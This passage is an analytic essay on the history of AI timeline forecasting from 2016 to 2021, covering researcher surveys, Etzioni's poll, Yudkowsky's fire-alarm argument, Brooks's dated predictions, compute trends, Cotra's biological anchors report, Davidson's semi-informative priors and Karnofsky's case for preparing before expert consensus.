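The team asked about a more demanding milestone than Müller and Bostrom had. Respondents estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Each gave three points on a probability curve. The team fitted a smooth curve to each person's points and averaged the curves, which gave a 10% chance within 9 years (by 2025) and a 50% chance within 45 years (by 2061).

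Some respondents were instead asked when all occupations would be fully automatable, meaning that machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Their average forecast reached 10% after 20 years and 50% after 122 years. Because jobs consist of tasks, the 50% date for jobs should have been no later than the one for tasks, but it was 77 years later. Repeats of the survey in 2022 and 2023 also found a large gap.

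Different people answered the two questions, so no one necessarily contradicted themselves. The most likely explanation is that most respondents had no settled view and worked out an answer from whatever the wording brought to mind. The word "occupation" may have made them think of the hardest jobs to automate, perhaps including their own. Depending on where they had studied, they thought it would take 80 to 124 years to automate an AI researcher's work, but only 31 to 46 years to automate a surgeon's.

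The forecasts also depended on whether respondents were given years and asked for probabilities, or given probabilities and asked for years. Grace and colleagues couldn't tell which version was more accurate, so they averaged the two. Respondents who took their first degree in Asia gave a 50% chance within 30 years, compared with 74 years for those who took it in North America. Seniority and citations made no difference, so counting only the most eminent researchers' answers wouldn't settle the disagreement.

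A planner should therefore put little weight on a median of 2061. The early end of the forecasts deserves more, because even the question wording that produced the latest dates gave a 10% chance within 20 years, the same as Karnofsky's figure. But the survey's 10% is an average of many curves, so it could mean that everyone sees a small chance, or that one researcher in ten is sure of an early date and the rest rule it out.

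Most respondents did not share Andrew Ng's view that there was nothing to work on. Forty-eight per cent wanted society to give research on reducing AI's risks higher priority, and 12% wanted it to have lower priority. The median respondent put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 5%.

Other surveys of the period produced similar medians. In Toby Walsh's *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), the median AI expert gave 2061 and the median roboticist 2065, although Walsh asked about most human professions rather than all of them. By late 2019, three years of progress in deep learning had not noticeably brought researchers' dates forward. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that machine-learning researchers then put the 50% date at 2060. Among those who had also answered in 2016, the forecast moved from 2062 to 2076, but the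 group was too small for the change to be statistically significant.

### Etzioni's poll

Oren Etzioni thought Bostrom's surveys had misled the public, and in March 2016 he had the main American association for AI send a single question to 193 of its fellows, researchers with long records of achievement in the field. He quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and asked when they thought we would achieve it. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 80 fellows (41%) replied. None expected it within 10 years, 7.5% expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5% expected it in more than 25 years, and 25% thought it would never happen.

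Etzioni described anything more than 25 years away as "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and concluded that few experts saw AI as a threat to humanity. His evidence has merit because the fellows knew the field well, they replied at about twice the rate of Grace's sample, and none of them expected superintelligence within a decade.

Allan Dafoe and Russell objected to the conclusion in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Russell had chosen "more than 25 years" in the poll while publicly warning about the danger, and Etzioni had not asked whether superintelligence would be a threat. Dafoe and Russell added that three quarters of the fellows expected superintelligence to arrive eventually, and that ignoring dangers more than 25 years away would mean ignoring those of climate change. Etzioni replied in print that both sides agreed on the need for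 data and that the rest would become clear with time.

The poll also can't test a claim like Karnofsky's, because each fellow had to choose one period. Someone who saw a 20% chance of superintelligence within 25 years would have chosen a later period. If every fellow had held that view, Etzioni would have found nobody expecting superintelligence within 25 years. His result counts against confident predictions of early superintelligence, but not against a one-in-ten chance of something less demanding.

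### Waiting for agreement

Yudkowsky drew a harsher conclusion from the gap in Grace's survey. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, he took the gap as a sign that researchers had no real model of future progress and gave whatever answer seemed respectable. He argued that people who wanted to wait until AGI was clearly near were assuming the field would eventually agree that it was, and he gave several reasons why it would not agree in time.

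Progress depends on what the leading researchers know, but people outside the leading project judge by what they know themselves, so the problem will look further from a solution to them than it is. Insiders have trouble judging progress too, because companies pay them to do things that are only just possible. Their work will always feel hard, even though better tools soon make last year's hard things easy. Yudkowsky estimated that in 2017 one graduate student could do in a week anything the whole field could do with neural networks about five years earlier.

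Milestones are also hard to interpret. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, people mostly learned that a machine can play chess without anything like general intelligence. AlphaGo's methods were more general, and Yudkowsky changed some of his views because of it, but nobody could tell from it whether AGI was ten years away.

Leading researchers had said they would believe AGI was near only if they saw how to build it with their existing tools, stopped finding their work difficult, or met a machine that struck them as truly intelligent. Yudkowsky thought these things would happen only when AGI had almost arrived. He added that if everyone ever agreed it was near, safety work would no longer be short of people, and those who had waited would have little to contribute.

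Some people acted before there was any agreement. Researchers endorsed a set of principles at Asilomar in 2017. In 2019, OpenAI at first withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2, and two Open Philanthropy staff members called for more people to train as security specialists. The fear of looking foolish evidently did not stop them, though most of them already took the subject seriously.

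ChatGPT is the obvious candidate for a fire alarm, and people did find it safer to speak up after it appeared. Within a year of its release, two things happened that few people in 2016 would have predicted. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and governments met in Britain to discuss AI safety.

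It did not create agreement that AGI was close. In January 2026 the roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, called the mood "peak popular hype" and thought it was the craziest of the many cycles he had seen in fifty years. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* lists earlier candidates for such an alarm, including winning at Go, passing a Turing test, creating art and driving cars. AI has since done all of these, but none led to wide agreement that AGI was imminent.

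Yudkowsky had allowed for something like this. He wrote that shortly before the end, the signs might become blatant enough for people to say without embarrassment that AGI was perhaps ten years away, and that others would still object. But his claim that AGI has no fire alarm is hard to refute, because under his definition any sign that people dispute counts as smoke, not as an alarm.

For planning, it matters more whether a partial alarm leaves enough time. Someone who waited for ChatGPT and then began 15 years of preparation would finish in late 2037. That is just before Ord's median of 2038, but at least six years too late if AI arrives within two to five years, as some people now expect. For a preparation that takes three years, waiting would have mattered much less. Yudkowsky's advice is therefore most convincing for slow work such as building a research field.

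### Brooks's dated predictions

Yudkowsky had complained that people who were sure AGI was decades away never wrote down what would be impossible in the next few years. Brooks, who spent much of his career at MIT and co-founded the robot maker iRobot, did something close to this on January 1, 2018, less than three months later. He published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and space travel, and promised to review them every year until 2050.

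In a 2017 essay on the "seven deadly sins" of AI predictions, Brooks argued that many forecasts fail because people see a machine perform one task and credit it with the wider competence that a person would need for the same task. They also extend exponential trends that are bound to level off. In his scorecard, he says he thinks people often wrongly assume that research, hype, large-scale deployment and changes in the economy all happen at the same speed. A laboratory may demonstrate something decades before many people use it.

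Many of his predictions take the form "no earlier than" a certain year. His latest review, Brooks, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (2026), settles seven of them ahead of time because he sees no chance of the events happening by the date. Nineteen remain open, none with a date before 2030. A selection from the two reviews shows how they stand:

| Prediction made in 2018 | Date | Brooks's verdict by 2026 |
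|---|---|---|
| General agreement on a "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | Between 2023 and 2027 | Correct: language models, in 2023 |
| A conversational agent that keeps long-term context and does not fall into repeated patterns | Laboratory 2023, in use 2025 | Too optimistic |
| Electric cars reach 30% of US car sales | Not before 2027 | Correct: under 8.5% in 2025 |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | Not before 2028 | Correct, settled early |
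| A robot that gives old people physical help with several tasks | Not before 2028 | Correct, settled early |
| A driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off in a major US city | Not before 2032 | Open |
| A robot that seems as intelligent and attentive as a dog | Not before 2048 | Open |

Brooks judges that his predictions have held up well and that he was, if anything, slightly too optimistic. That seems right for robots and the spread of new products. Progress there was slow, as he expected, although many companies had promised it would be fast.

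Brooks grades his own predictions, however, and some of his decisions are debatable. Waymo, Google's sister company, already carries paying passengers in cars with no driver. Brooks does not count these cars as truly driverless because remote staff can give them instructions when they get stuck, although he relaxed that standard for the prediction about 50 cities. He counts language models as the successor to deep learning, but they are themselves deep neural networks. He admits that he was lucky with the date and had no idea that language models would be the next big thing. A prediction that something will not happen before a given year is also correct if it never happens, so a forecaster who expects everything to take a long time can build a good record.

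Brooks's list is a weak test of the case for preparing early because it omits AI that writes software, proves theorems or does scientific research. These abilities bear directly on Karnofsky's idea of transformative AI and have advanced much faster than household robots. In January 2026 Brooks acknowledged "real progress" in coding assistants, though he called the field narrow. He may well be right that AI will take decades to spread through homes and streets, but a system kept in a data centre could be dangerous long before that.

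### A trend that could not last

Brooks's warning about exponentials applied to a chart in OpenAI's *AI and Compute* (May 2018), which estimated the compute used to produce well-known AI results since 2012. Where possible, the analysts counted the operations needed for one training example and multiplied by the number of examples and passes through the data. Otherwise they used the number of chips, their speed and the days of training, usually assuming that the chips ran at a third of their capacity. They aimed to be right within a factor of two or three.

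On these estimates, the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months, or grown roughly tenfold each year. It had grown more than 300,000-fold between AlexNet, the image-recognition network of 2012, and AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program of 2017. If it had doubled every two years, as computing hardware had long tended to do, it would have grown sevenfold. Faster chips explained part of the growth, but most of it came from researchers who found ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them.

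OpenAI thought it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would soon stop. The largest runs used hardware that cost only a few million dollars, while the world spent about $1 trillion a year on hardware. OpenAI conceded that cost and physics would eventually set limits, but argued that even a reasonable possibility of rapid progress made it critical to start work on safety and misuse at once. Karnofsky made the same argument from a different kind of evidence.

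The case against the trend's lasting was a matter of arithmetic. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, reckoned that the price of a given amount of compute was falling tenfold every 4 to 12 years, while the amount in the largest experiment grew tenfold every year. The cost of the largest experiment was therefore rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. He started from about $10 million for AlphaGo Zero and asked when the money would run out:

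- A technology company that could spend $20 billion on one experiment would reach its limit in about 3.7 to 4.6 years.
- The US government, spending 1% of national income as it had on the atomic bomb, could pay $200 billion and would reach its limit in 5 to 6 years.
- Specialised chips that made compute a thousand times cheaper would add another 3 to 4 years.

Carey concluded that the trend could last 3.5 to 10 years at most, unless AI made the economy grow at an unheard-of rate. OpenAI's Greg Brockman told a congressional hearing that the company expected the trend to continue for another five years. By Carey's figures, private companies would drop out before then.

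Carey was right about the rate. AlphaGo Zero was an exceptionally large training run, and no known run exceeded it until 2021. Growth then resumed at a slower but still extraordinary pace. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimated in November 2026 that compute for the leading language models had grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. Over six years, that rate multiplies compute about 16,000 times, compared with about 2.4 million times at the rate OpenAI measured. Anyone who took the slowdown to mean that growth would soon become modest was still badly wrong.

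AI spending is now closer to the limit set by cost. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts capital spending on AI at close to $1 trillion a year, about as much as OpenAI's figure for the world's entire hardware budget in 2018. If the leading labs end up using most of the world's AI compute, they can keep increasing their compute at the same pace only if total production speeds up, which would require dramatic economic changes.

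Carey also projected that if the trend continued for another 3.5 years, the largest experiment would use as much compute as simulating a human brain for 18 years, based on a middle estimate of what such a simulation requires. An AI with that much compute, and a learning method as efficient as a person's, might learn what an 18-year-old knows. The lowest and highest estimates differed by a factor of more than 100 billion. AI experiments had already exceeded the lowest in 2018, and would not reach the highest before funding ran out.

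## 2020 and 2021: forecasts based on computing power

Carey had worked out how long anyone could keep paying for larger training runs, but not how capable the resulting systems would be. Karnofsky's 2016 forecast had a similar gap, because he could not say how many discoveries beyond deep learning transformative AI would require. Two OpenAI results in 2020 suggested that money might matter more than discoveries.

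The first was *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. Jared Kaplan and colleagues trained language models of many sizes and measured how badly each predicted the next word. The error fell along a smooth curve as they added compute, provided they also enlarged the model and its training text. Each tenfold increase in compute lowered the error by about 11%. The second was GPT-3, a language model that differed from GPT-2 mainly in size. It had 175 billion weights, more than a hundred times as many. OpenAI had trained it only to predict text, but it could translate, answer questions and do simple arithmetic after seeing a few examples.

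A forecaster who expected such gains to continue could estimate when someone would be able to pay for transformative AI, rather than when someone would discover how to build it. Other evidence also supported treating compute as the main obstacle. Epoch AI points out that researchers had proposed many of the successful methods of the 2010s decades earlier, and that these methods became competitive only when enough compute was available. Compute is also much easier to measure than ideas, though that doesn't make it more important.

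The scaling laws related compute to a model's error in predicting words, but nobody knew how small that error would have to be before a model could do the work of a scientist. Forecasters needed another way to estimate how much compute would be enough.

### The biological anchors report

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, used the human brain as a reference point to forecast when an AI project could afford to train a "transformative model", a single model whose copies would together amount to transformative AI. She shared her work in September 2020 as a *Draft report on AI timelines*, and asked readers not to spread its charts widely because many of the numbers were still changing.

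She started by estimating how much the brain computes. Her colleague Joe Carlsmith had just finished a study of this, which Scott Alexander (2022) summarises in *Biological Anchors*. The brain has about 10¹⁵ (a 1 followed by fifteen zeros) synapses, the connections between its nerve cells. Each passes on about one signal a second, and each signal is roughly equivalent to one FLOP. That makes about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, although Carlsmith's range ran from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷.

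Cotra then raised the figure tenfold, to 10¹⁶, because engineers usually build less efficient things than evolution does. She also compared existing AI systems with animals whose brains do a similar amount of computation. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft, used about as much computation as a honeybee's brain and seemed to her about as sophisticated. Alexander asked which abilities this comparison was based on.

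A Japanese supercomputer could already perform 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, so the hardware to run such a model existed. Training it would take far more computation. Cotra estimated that a model of this size would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ weights, well over a thousand times as many as GPT-3. Using the scaling laws, she put the number of training examples at about 10¹³. If each example takes one second's worth of computation, or 10¹⁶ FLOP, training takes 10²⁹ FLOP in total. Her full calculation, which used ranges instead of single values, centred on about 10³⁰.

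But one example may take much longer than a second. A language model's prediction of the next word can be checked immediately, while someone who starts a company may wait ten years to learn whether the plan was good. Cotra called this length of time the horizon length, and measured it by the time a person would need to process the same material. A longer horizon multiplies the compute needed for each example. She did not know which horizon transformative AI would need, so she used three ranges: up to about 17 minutes, about 17 minutes to 12 days, and about 12 days to 32 years.

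Cotra added three comparisons. The first two do not depend on a horizon in the same way, and the third fixes it at several years. The first was with the brain activity of a person growing up, about 10²⁴ FLOP, which she adjusted upwards to 10²⁸, partly because people build less efficiently than nature does. The second was with evolution, which needed far more computation. She counted every nervous system since the first neurons and treated the average animal as a nematode, a tiny worm. The third was with the human genome, which contains far less information than the brain it helps to build. A model with only as many weights as the genome has bytes would need fewer examples, but each would take years to play out.

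| Comparison | Typical training requirement in FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| One human lifetime, to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, short horizon | 10³² | 20% |
| Human genome | 10³³ | 10% |
| Brain-sized network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, long horizon | 10³⁷ | 15% |
| All of evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these is enough | – | 10% |

Cotra weighted each comparison by how likely she thought it was to give the right requirement. She gave little weight to the human lifetime comparison because it implied a requirement so low that transformative AI should already have existed or been very close.

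### From a requirement to a year

All these requirements assume 2020 training methods. At 2020 prices, a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the medium-horizon model would have cost about $300 quadrillion. Cotra estimated three trends that would make it affordable.

- **Better algorithms.** The compute needed for a given result would halve every two to three years.
- **Cheaper hardware.** A dollar would buy 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2025, and twice as much every 2.5 years after that.
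- **Higher spending.** The most expensive training run would cost $1 billion in 2025. The figure would then double every two years until it reached 1% of the national income of the largest economy, which would itself grow by 3% a year.

The spending forecast was bold for its time, since AlphaStar's final training run had cost around $1 million. Cotra justified the ceiling by pointing to what governments had spent on the atomic bomb and the Moon landings.

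Her inputs are enough to calculate a date for the medium-horizon model. The table is based on an American economy that starts at about $21 trillion in 2020 and on algorithms that improve fast enough to halve the computing power needed every 2.5 years, the middle of her range.

| Year | FLOP needed | FLOP per dollar | Largest budget | FLOP affordable | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 7.5 × 10³³ | 4 × 10¹⁷ | $1 billion | 4 × 10²⁶ | 19 million times |
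| 2035 | 4.7 × 10³² | 6.4 × 10¹⁸ | $32 billion | 2 × 10²⁹ | 2,300 times |
| 2040 | 1.2 × 10³² | 2.6 × 10¹⁹ | $181 billion | 4.6 × 10³⁰ | 25 times |
| 2045 | 2.9 × 10³¹ | 10²⁰ | $440 billion | 4.5 × 10³¹ | None |

Spending reaches its ceiling in about 2042, and someone can afford the model in 2044. From 2025 on, each of the three trends closes about a third of the gap. Cotra's own forecasting model let each trend slow down as it approached a limit, which pushes dates later, and used a wide range of possible values instead of the single requirement of 3 × 10³⁴.

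Combining all the comparisons, she estimated that the chance that someone could afford a transformative model was about 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. She thought the median could plausibly be as early as 2040 or as late as 2080.

These are estimates of when developers could afford the compute. AI might arrive later if they run short of data or suitable training tasks, or if a government stops them. It might arrive earlier if they find a cheaper route, such as a system that is superhuman at a few important jobs and poor at the rest. Cotra guessed that these possibilities roughly cancelled out around the median. She thought the model's probabilities were too high for the near term, because there was little time to find cheaper routes, and too low for later decades. She later said that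 she had put the probability at roughly 15% by 2036 at the time. In 2022 she moved her median to 2040.

### Seventeen orders of magnitude

The most obvious reason to doubt the method is that its answers vary so widely. Before Cotra's adjustments, the estimated requirements ranged from 10²⁴ to 10⁴¹ FLOP, a factor of a hundred quadrillion. Alexander imagined a pessimist saying that such a range barely constrains anyone's expectations.

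Even an uncertain estimate of the compute a model needs helps constrain the date, because the compute someone can afford grows exponentially. In the worked example, the gap between what a model needs and what someone can pay for shrinks by a factor of about 2.5 each year until spending reaches its ceiling. A requirement a thousand times larger therefore delays the date by only 8 to 12 years. The median moved from 2052 to about 2065 when Alexander changed several inputs at once: he shifted the weights, cut the spending ceiling to a tenth, slowed economic growth and the fall in hardware prices, and let algorithms improve faster.

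This robustness depends on the trends, and an error in a growth rate compounds over decades. Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on one study of image recognition, which found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 network, had halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers could not yet optimise for it directly, as they can for a simple, well-defined test. Using the study's rate in the worked example brings the date forward from 2044 to 2038, about as much as a hundredfold cut in the requirement would. Yet Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model, in a passage that Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) quotes at length.

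The blogger Nostalgebraist objected that the model was little more than an assumption that hardware would keep getting cheaper. That objection is too strong for the medium-horizon case, where hardware closes only about a third of the gap. It is fairer for the evolution comparison, which takes so long to reach that spending and algorithms may both hit their limits first. The broader complaint, that a few rough guesses decided the result of a very long report, was valid.

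### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky thought the whole approach was a mistake, and that more accurate inputs would not help. His essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) consists largely of invented conversations with people who had tried something similar. It opens with the roboticist Hans Moravec, whose 1988 book *Mind Children* estimated the brain's computing power at about 10¹³ operations per second and forecast that supercomputers would match it by about 2010. Moravec expected human-level AI at about the same time. The supercomputers arrived in 2008, but human-level AI did not follow.

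Yudkowsky argued that the date depends on three things:

- how much computing power is available;
- how much people know about building AI;
- how much computing power they need at a given level of knowledge.

Forecasters can read the first off a chart, but they have no good measure of the second and know almost nothing about the third. Not knowing any one of them is enough to ruin the forecast. The brain shows that some arrangement of 10¹⁵ synapses is intelligent, but it doesn't show how much compute a very different machine would need. Yudkowsky compared using the brain to estimate compute with using its 20 watts to estimate how much power the first intelligent machine will use. Alexander gave the similar example of a Victorian who notices that the Moon travels through space and predicts that people will do so once they can build ships as large as the Moon.

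Yudkowsky thought that averaging several such estimates and putting wide margins around them does not help if they all measure the wrong thing. He also thought the errors would mostly be overestimates. An estimate based on the most efficient method known today will tend to be too high, because researchers are looking for more efficient ones and have decades to find them.

Cotra's model included better algorithms, but only as a steady reduction in the compute required. Yudkowsky thought this misdescribed how the field advances. If algorithms had simply become about 50 times more efficient since 2006, he argued, the methods of 2006 with 50 times as much compute should match anything deep learning could do in 2021. He did not believe they could, since new methods can do things that older ones could not do with any realistic amount of compute.

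Moravec's failure counts against forecasts that consider only hardware. Unlike Moravec, Cotra had a measured relationship between compute and performance in the kind of system that companies were building. This narrowed the third of Yudkowsky's unknowns but did not remove it, because Cotra still relied on the comparison with brains to get from predicting words to transforming the economy. Yudkowsky's criticism is therefore stronger against the brain comparisons than against the idea that larger models would keep improving.

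Yudkowsky also noticed that a median of 2050, published in 2020, fitted an old joke that forecasters always put strong AI thirty years away. Vinge named thirty years in 1993 and Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave a median of about 27 years, but the main estimate in Grace's survey was 45 years. Still, Cotra had many inputs to choose, and readers should be a little suspicious of her choices when the result agrees with what people already expect. Alexander had the same worry. Four of the six comparisons gave dates within twenty years of 2050, although they had almost nothing in common, and forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus, who may have read Cotra's report, had a median of 2052.

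In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021), Karnofsky called Cotra's method the biggest input into his view, apart from his trust in other people's judgement. He thought most of Yudkowsky's criticism was aimed at assumptions Cotra had explicitly not made about how people would build transformative AI. In a separate essay, *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he defended the method as a way to set limits on when transformative AI would arrive.

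On this reading, training one giant model is a crude and expensive way to get transformative AI, so transformative AI should arrive by roughly the year when someone can afford to train that model. This answers much of Yudkowsky's objection, because an upper limit is still useful if a cheaper method turns up first. But the limit holds only if a giant model trained with 2020 methods would be transformative, and Cotra herself put a 10% chance on none of her requirements being high enough.

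The dispute between Yudkowsky and Cotra mattered less for deciding when to prepare than its tone suggests. Yudkowsky gave few dates, but he expected AI sooner than Cotra did. If he was right that nobody can time its arrival until it is very close, nobody could safely put off work that takes 15 years. Cotra's report was a bigger challenge to people who were sure that advanced AI was a century away, since they would now have to say which of its trends would stop.

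It also gave later forecasters a definite framework to revise. In a comment on the draft, the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo compared it to a climate model, in contrast to methods that merely extend a trend line or poll people with loosely relevant credentials. Someone who expected data to be scarcer than compute could add that assumption and get a later date. According to the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), two other models took their training requirements from the same method.

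### An estimate from ignorance

Tom Davidson, another researcher at Open Philanthropy, left out nearly everything that Cotra had tried to measure. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began. Each year this person learns how many people are working on AI, how much compute they use, and that nobody has built AGI yet. He defined AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any person, at no greater cost. He asked what this person should believe in 2021 about the years ahead.

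He started from a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised for events with unknown odds. In Laplace's example, someone who knows only that the sun has risen on each of the last *N* days should put the chance that it rises tomorrow at (*N* + 1)/(*N* + 2). Applied to 64 years without AGI, the rule gives a 1 in 66 chance of AGI in the next year and about a 20% chance by 2036.

Davidson did not trust this result, because the same rule gives a 50% chance that researchers would have built AGI in their very first year, and a 91% chance within ten. Nobody should expect that of such an ambitious project. So he replaced Laplace's starting figure with a lower one, *p*. If researchers have a chance *p* of succeeding in the first year and then fail for *n* years, their chance in the next year is:

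1 / (1/*p* + *n*)

With *p* at 1/300, the chance of success the next year after 64 failures is 1/(300 + 64), or 1 in 364. The chance of failing again is 363/364 that year, 364/365 the year after, and so on through 2036. These sixteen fractions multiply to 363/379, or 95.8%, because the terms in between cancel. That leaves a 4.2% chance of AGI by 2036.

The answer depends above all on *p*. With *p* at 1/1000 it is 1.5%, and with *p* at 1/100 it is 8.9%. Davidson looked for guidance in four kinds of comparable case:

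- He listed 11 ambitious goals that scientific fields had reached, with a median time of 75 years. After allowing for having picked successes, he cautiously assumed a 25% chance of success within a century, which gives about 1/300.
- Technologies that transform work and society are rare, which suggests a figure below 1/130.
- Researchers are attempting many other transformative technologies, and a high figure for each would imply an implausible number of successes. He took this to suggest a limit of 1/100 or lower.
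- An unsolved mathematical conjecture of note has about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in a given year.

He called all of these arguments fairly weak, and considered the conjectures the least informative even though they had the best data.

Davidson's central figure of 8% is about twice the result from counting years. Time is a poor measure of effort when a field is growing fast, since one year of AI research in the 2020s involves far more people and computers than one year in the 1960s. Davidson therefore repeated the calculation with two other measures of effort. Growth in total researcher-years gave about 8% by 2036, and growth in the compute used for the largest systems gave about 15%. Both inputs were growing so quickly that the next 16 years would add an unusually large amount of effort relative to the total so far.

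He gave each of the three versions a weight of 30% and kept 10% for the possibility that AGI is impossible. With those weights, the average of 4%, 8%, 15% and zero is 8.1%. His full calculation also allowed for a later starting date and gave less weight to versions that had made the failure to build AGI to date more surprising. It also came to about 8%. Other inputs he found plausible gave results from 1% to 18%. His central estimate for AGI by 2100 was only 20%.

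This evidence is limited because Davidson had no data on how close AI systems were to AGI, which many people would consider the most important thing to know. He admitted that his figures for the next few years were probably too high for that reason. The estimate is more useful against the argument that sixty years of failure make AGI by 2036 absurd. In his formula, 64 years of failure only reduce the yearly chance from 1 in 300 to 1 in 364. To get a probability much below 5%, one must assume that even in 1956, before the first attempt, AGI should have been expected to take hundreds or thousands of years. Sceptics may hold that view, but they need a reason for it other than the failures.

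### Waiting for the experts

Karnofsky brought this work together in 2021 in a series of essays on the "most important century", which argued that the present century might decide humanity's long-term future because of AI. Karnofsky, in *AI Timelines*, put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. The estimates he drew on were these:

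| Source | By 2036 | Mid-century | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of AI researchers | About 20% | 50% by 2060 | About 70% |
| Cotra's biological anchors | Over 10% | 50% by 2055 | About 80% |
| Davidson's estimate from ignorance | 8% | 13% by 2060 | 20% |
| Karnofsky's overall view | Over 10% | 50% by 2060 | About two thirds |

His figure for 2036 was about the same as in 2016, when Open Philanthropy had little more than private conversations to support it. Now readers could look up the assumptions behind it and change them. He also cited a projection based on economic history, which implied that the world economy would begin growing explosively, by more than 30% a year, between 2043 and 2065.

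Karnofsky still expected most readers to remain unconvinced. He described a sceptic who finds the subject too wild to assess, sees only a small group of similar people discussing it, and asks to hear about it again once hundreds or thousands of experts agree, as they do on climate change. He sympathised with most of this and agreed that the group was small and insular. But no field of experts on AI timelines existed, and he did not think AI researchers could simply fill that role. He compared relying on them to asking solar-power or oil companies to forecast climate change, since such companies have some relevant knowledge but specialise in something else. He gave three reasons not to wait for expert agreement.

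His first argument was that there might not be time to wait for a field of experts to form. He compared the situation to a slow-motion version of the Covid pandemic, in which evidence of something big is available but does not fit the patterns that institutions are used to handling. He also asked readers to imagine that greenhouse gas emissions had only recently started to rise and that climate science did not exist. In that case, he argued, it would be a very bad idea to wait decades for the field to form before cutting emissions.

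This works only for someone who already accepts that AI may come soon, which is what the sceptic wants experts to settle. Epidemiologists knew from earlier pandemics what a new one could do, but transformative AI had no such record. Even without the analogies, the reply has some force. A sceptic who thinks Karnofsky has only a one-in-four chance of being right about the odds should still put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 above 2%. That may justify some cheap preparation, such as training researchers, but hardly an expensive programme or a strict law.

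Karnofsky's second reason was that spreading the hypothesis was the best way to find out whether it was wrong. He cited the internet rule that the fastest way to get a right answer is to post a wrong one. He and his colleagues had at first talked to AI researchers and economists, but their own arguments were too vague for anyone to refute. They then wrote the technical reports and commissioned outside reviews, and he thought the hypothesis had survived. If someone had a devastating objection but was staying silent because the idea seemed silly, more attention might draw it out.

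Writing the arguments down made them easier to attack, as Yudkowsky's essay later that year showed. But Yudkowsky had argued about AI timelines for longer than Karnofsky had, and he thought the forecast dates were too late. No unknown outsider appeared with a decisive case for much later dates. Perhaps there was no such case, or perhaps outsiders still had no reason to spend weeks on a 169-page draft. Publicity also attracts people who like a hypothesis, but their support does not test it.

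Karnofsky's third reason was that anyone who always waits for consensus will never be early. He had co-founded GiveWell, which recommends charities based on careful trials, and people used to warn him that this standard would miss some of the best opportunities. He accepted some risk of fooling himself so that he could do the right thing when it mattered most. This is a good reason not to ignore every idea that lacks expert support, but it applies equally to false ideas, and most fringe ideas are false. Karnofsky's answer was to look hard for flaws first and act only if the lack of consensus was the sole objection left, so his approach depends on how well that search is done.

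These forecasts came from a small group of people, which was a serious problem. Open Philanthropy employed Cotra, Davidson and Carlsmith, used their forecasts to guide its grants, and was probably the largest funder in AI safety. Its staff had good reasons to want accurate answers, but people who doubted the subject were unlikely to apply for jobs there. Cotra's forecast relied on Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's computing power, and Karnofsky's relied on both, so the reports did not independently support one another.

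The group sought outside opinions. Machine-learning researchers reviewed Cotra's report, Carlsmith had more than 20 conversations with experts, and Davidson published reviews by three academics. Karnofsky acknowledged that some reviewers disagreed on significant points, but said that none of the disagreements seemed to show that the reports contradicted a clear expert consensus. That is an easy standard to meet, since he also said that the subject had no expert consensus. Reviewers can also catch errors in a calculation without being able to judge whether comparing AI to brains is a good idea.

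### The deadline before the arrival date

All these forecasts predicted the year AI would arrive. In October 2020 Kokotajlo, who wrote the scenario *What 2026 Looks Like* the following year, argued that people trying to reduce the danger should focus instead on the "point of no return", the day when they could no longer do much to change the outcome. He thought it might come years before AI transformed the economy or surpassed people at everything.

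In his comment on Cotra's draft, he wanted people to use her framework to forecast this earlier date instead. The chance to act could disappear early in several ways. For example, companies might commit to a design that nobody knows how to make safe, or competition between countries might become too intense for any of them to accept limits. AI that is good at persuasion but otherwise unremarkable could damage public debate so badly that people stop agreeing on what the danger is.

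The case for preparing early is stronger if the point of no return comes before AI does. A preparation that takes 15 years and starts in 2021 would be ready in 2036. Cotra estimated at the time that there was about a 15% chance AI would arrive by then. If the point of no return comes five years before AI does, the preparation would be too late unless AI arrives after 2041. Linear interpolation between her estimates for 2036 and 2050 gives about a 28% chance that AI arrives by 2041, so the risk nearly doubles under the same forecast.

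A point of no return is even harder to forecast than the arrival of AI because nobody can observe it directly, and people might not recognise it after it had passed. It could also come later than the arrival date, if the first transformative systems are easy to control and leave time for more work. Preparations also need not share one deadline. Safety researchers can use a new technique until developers train the system it is meant for, whereas a company must secure its weights before it trains the first model that a hostile state would find dangerous enough to steal.

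## 2022 to 2026: how the forecasts were tested

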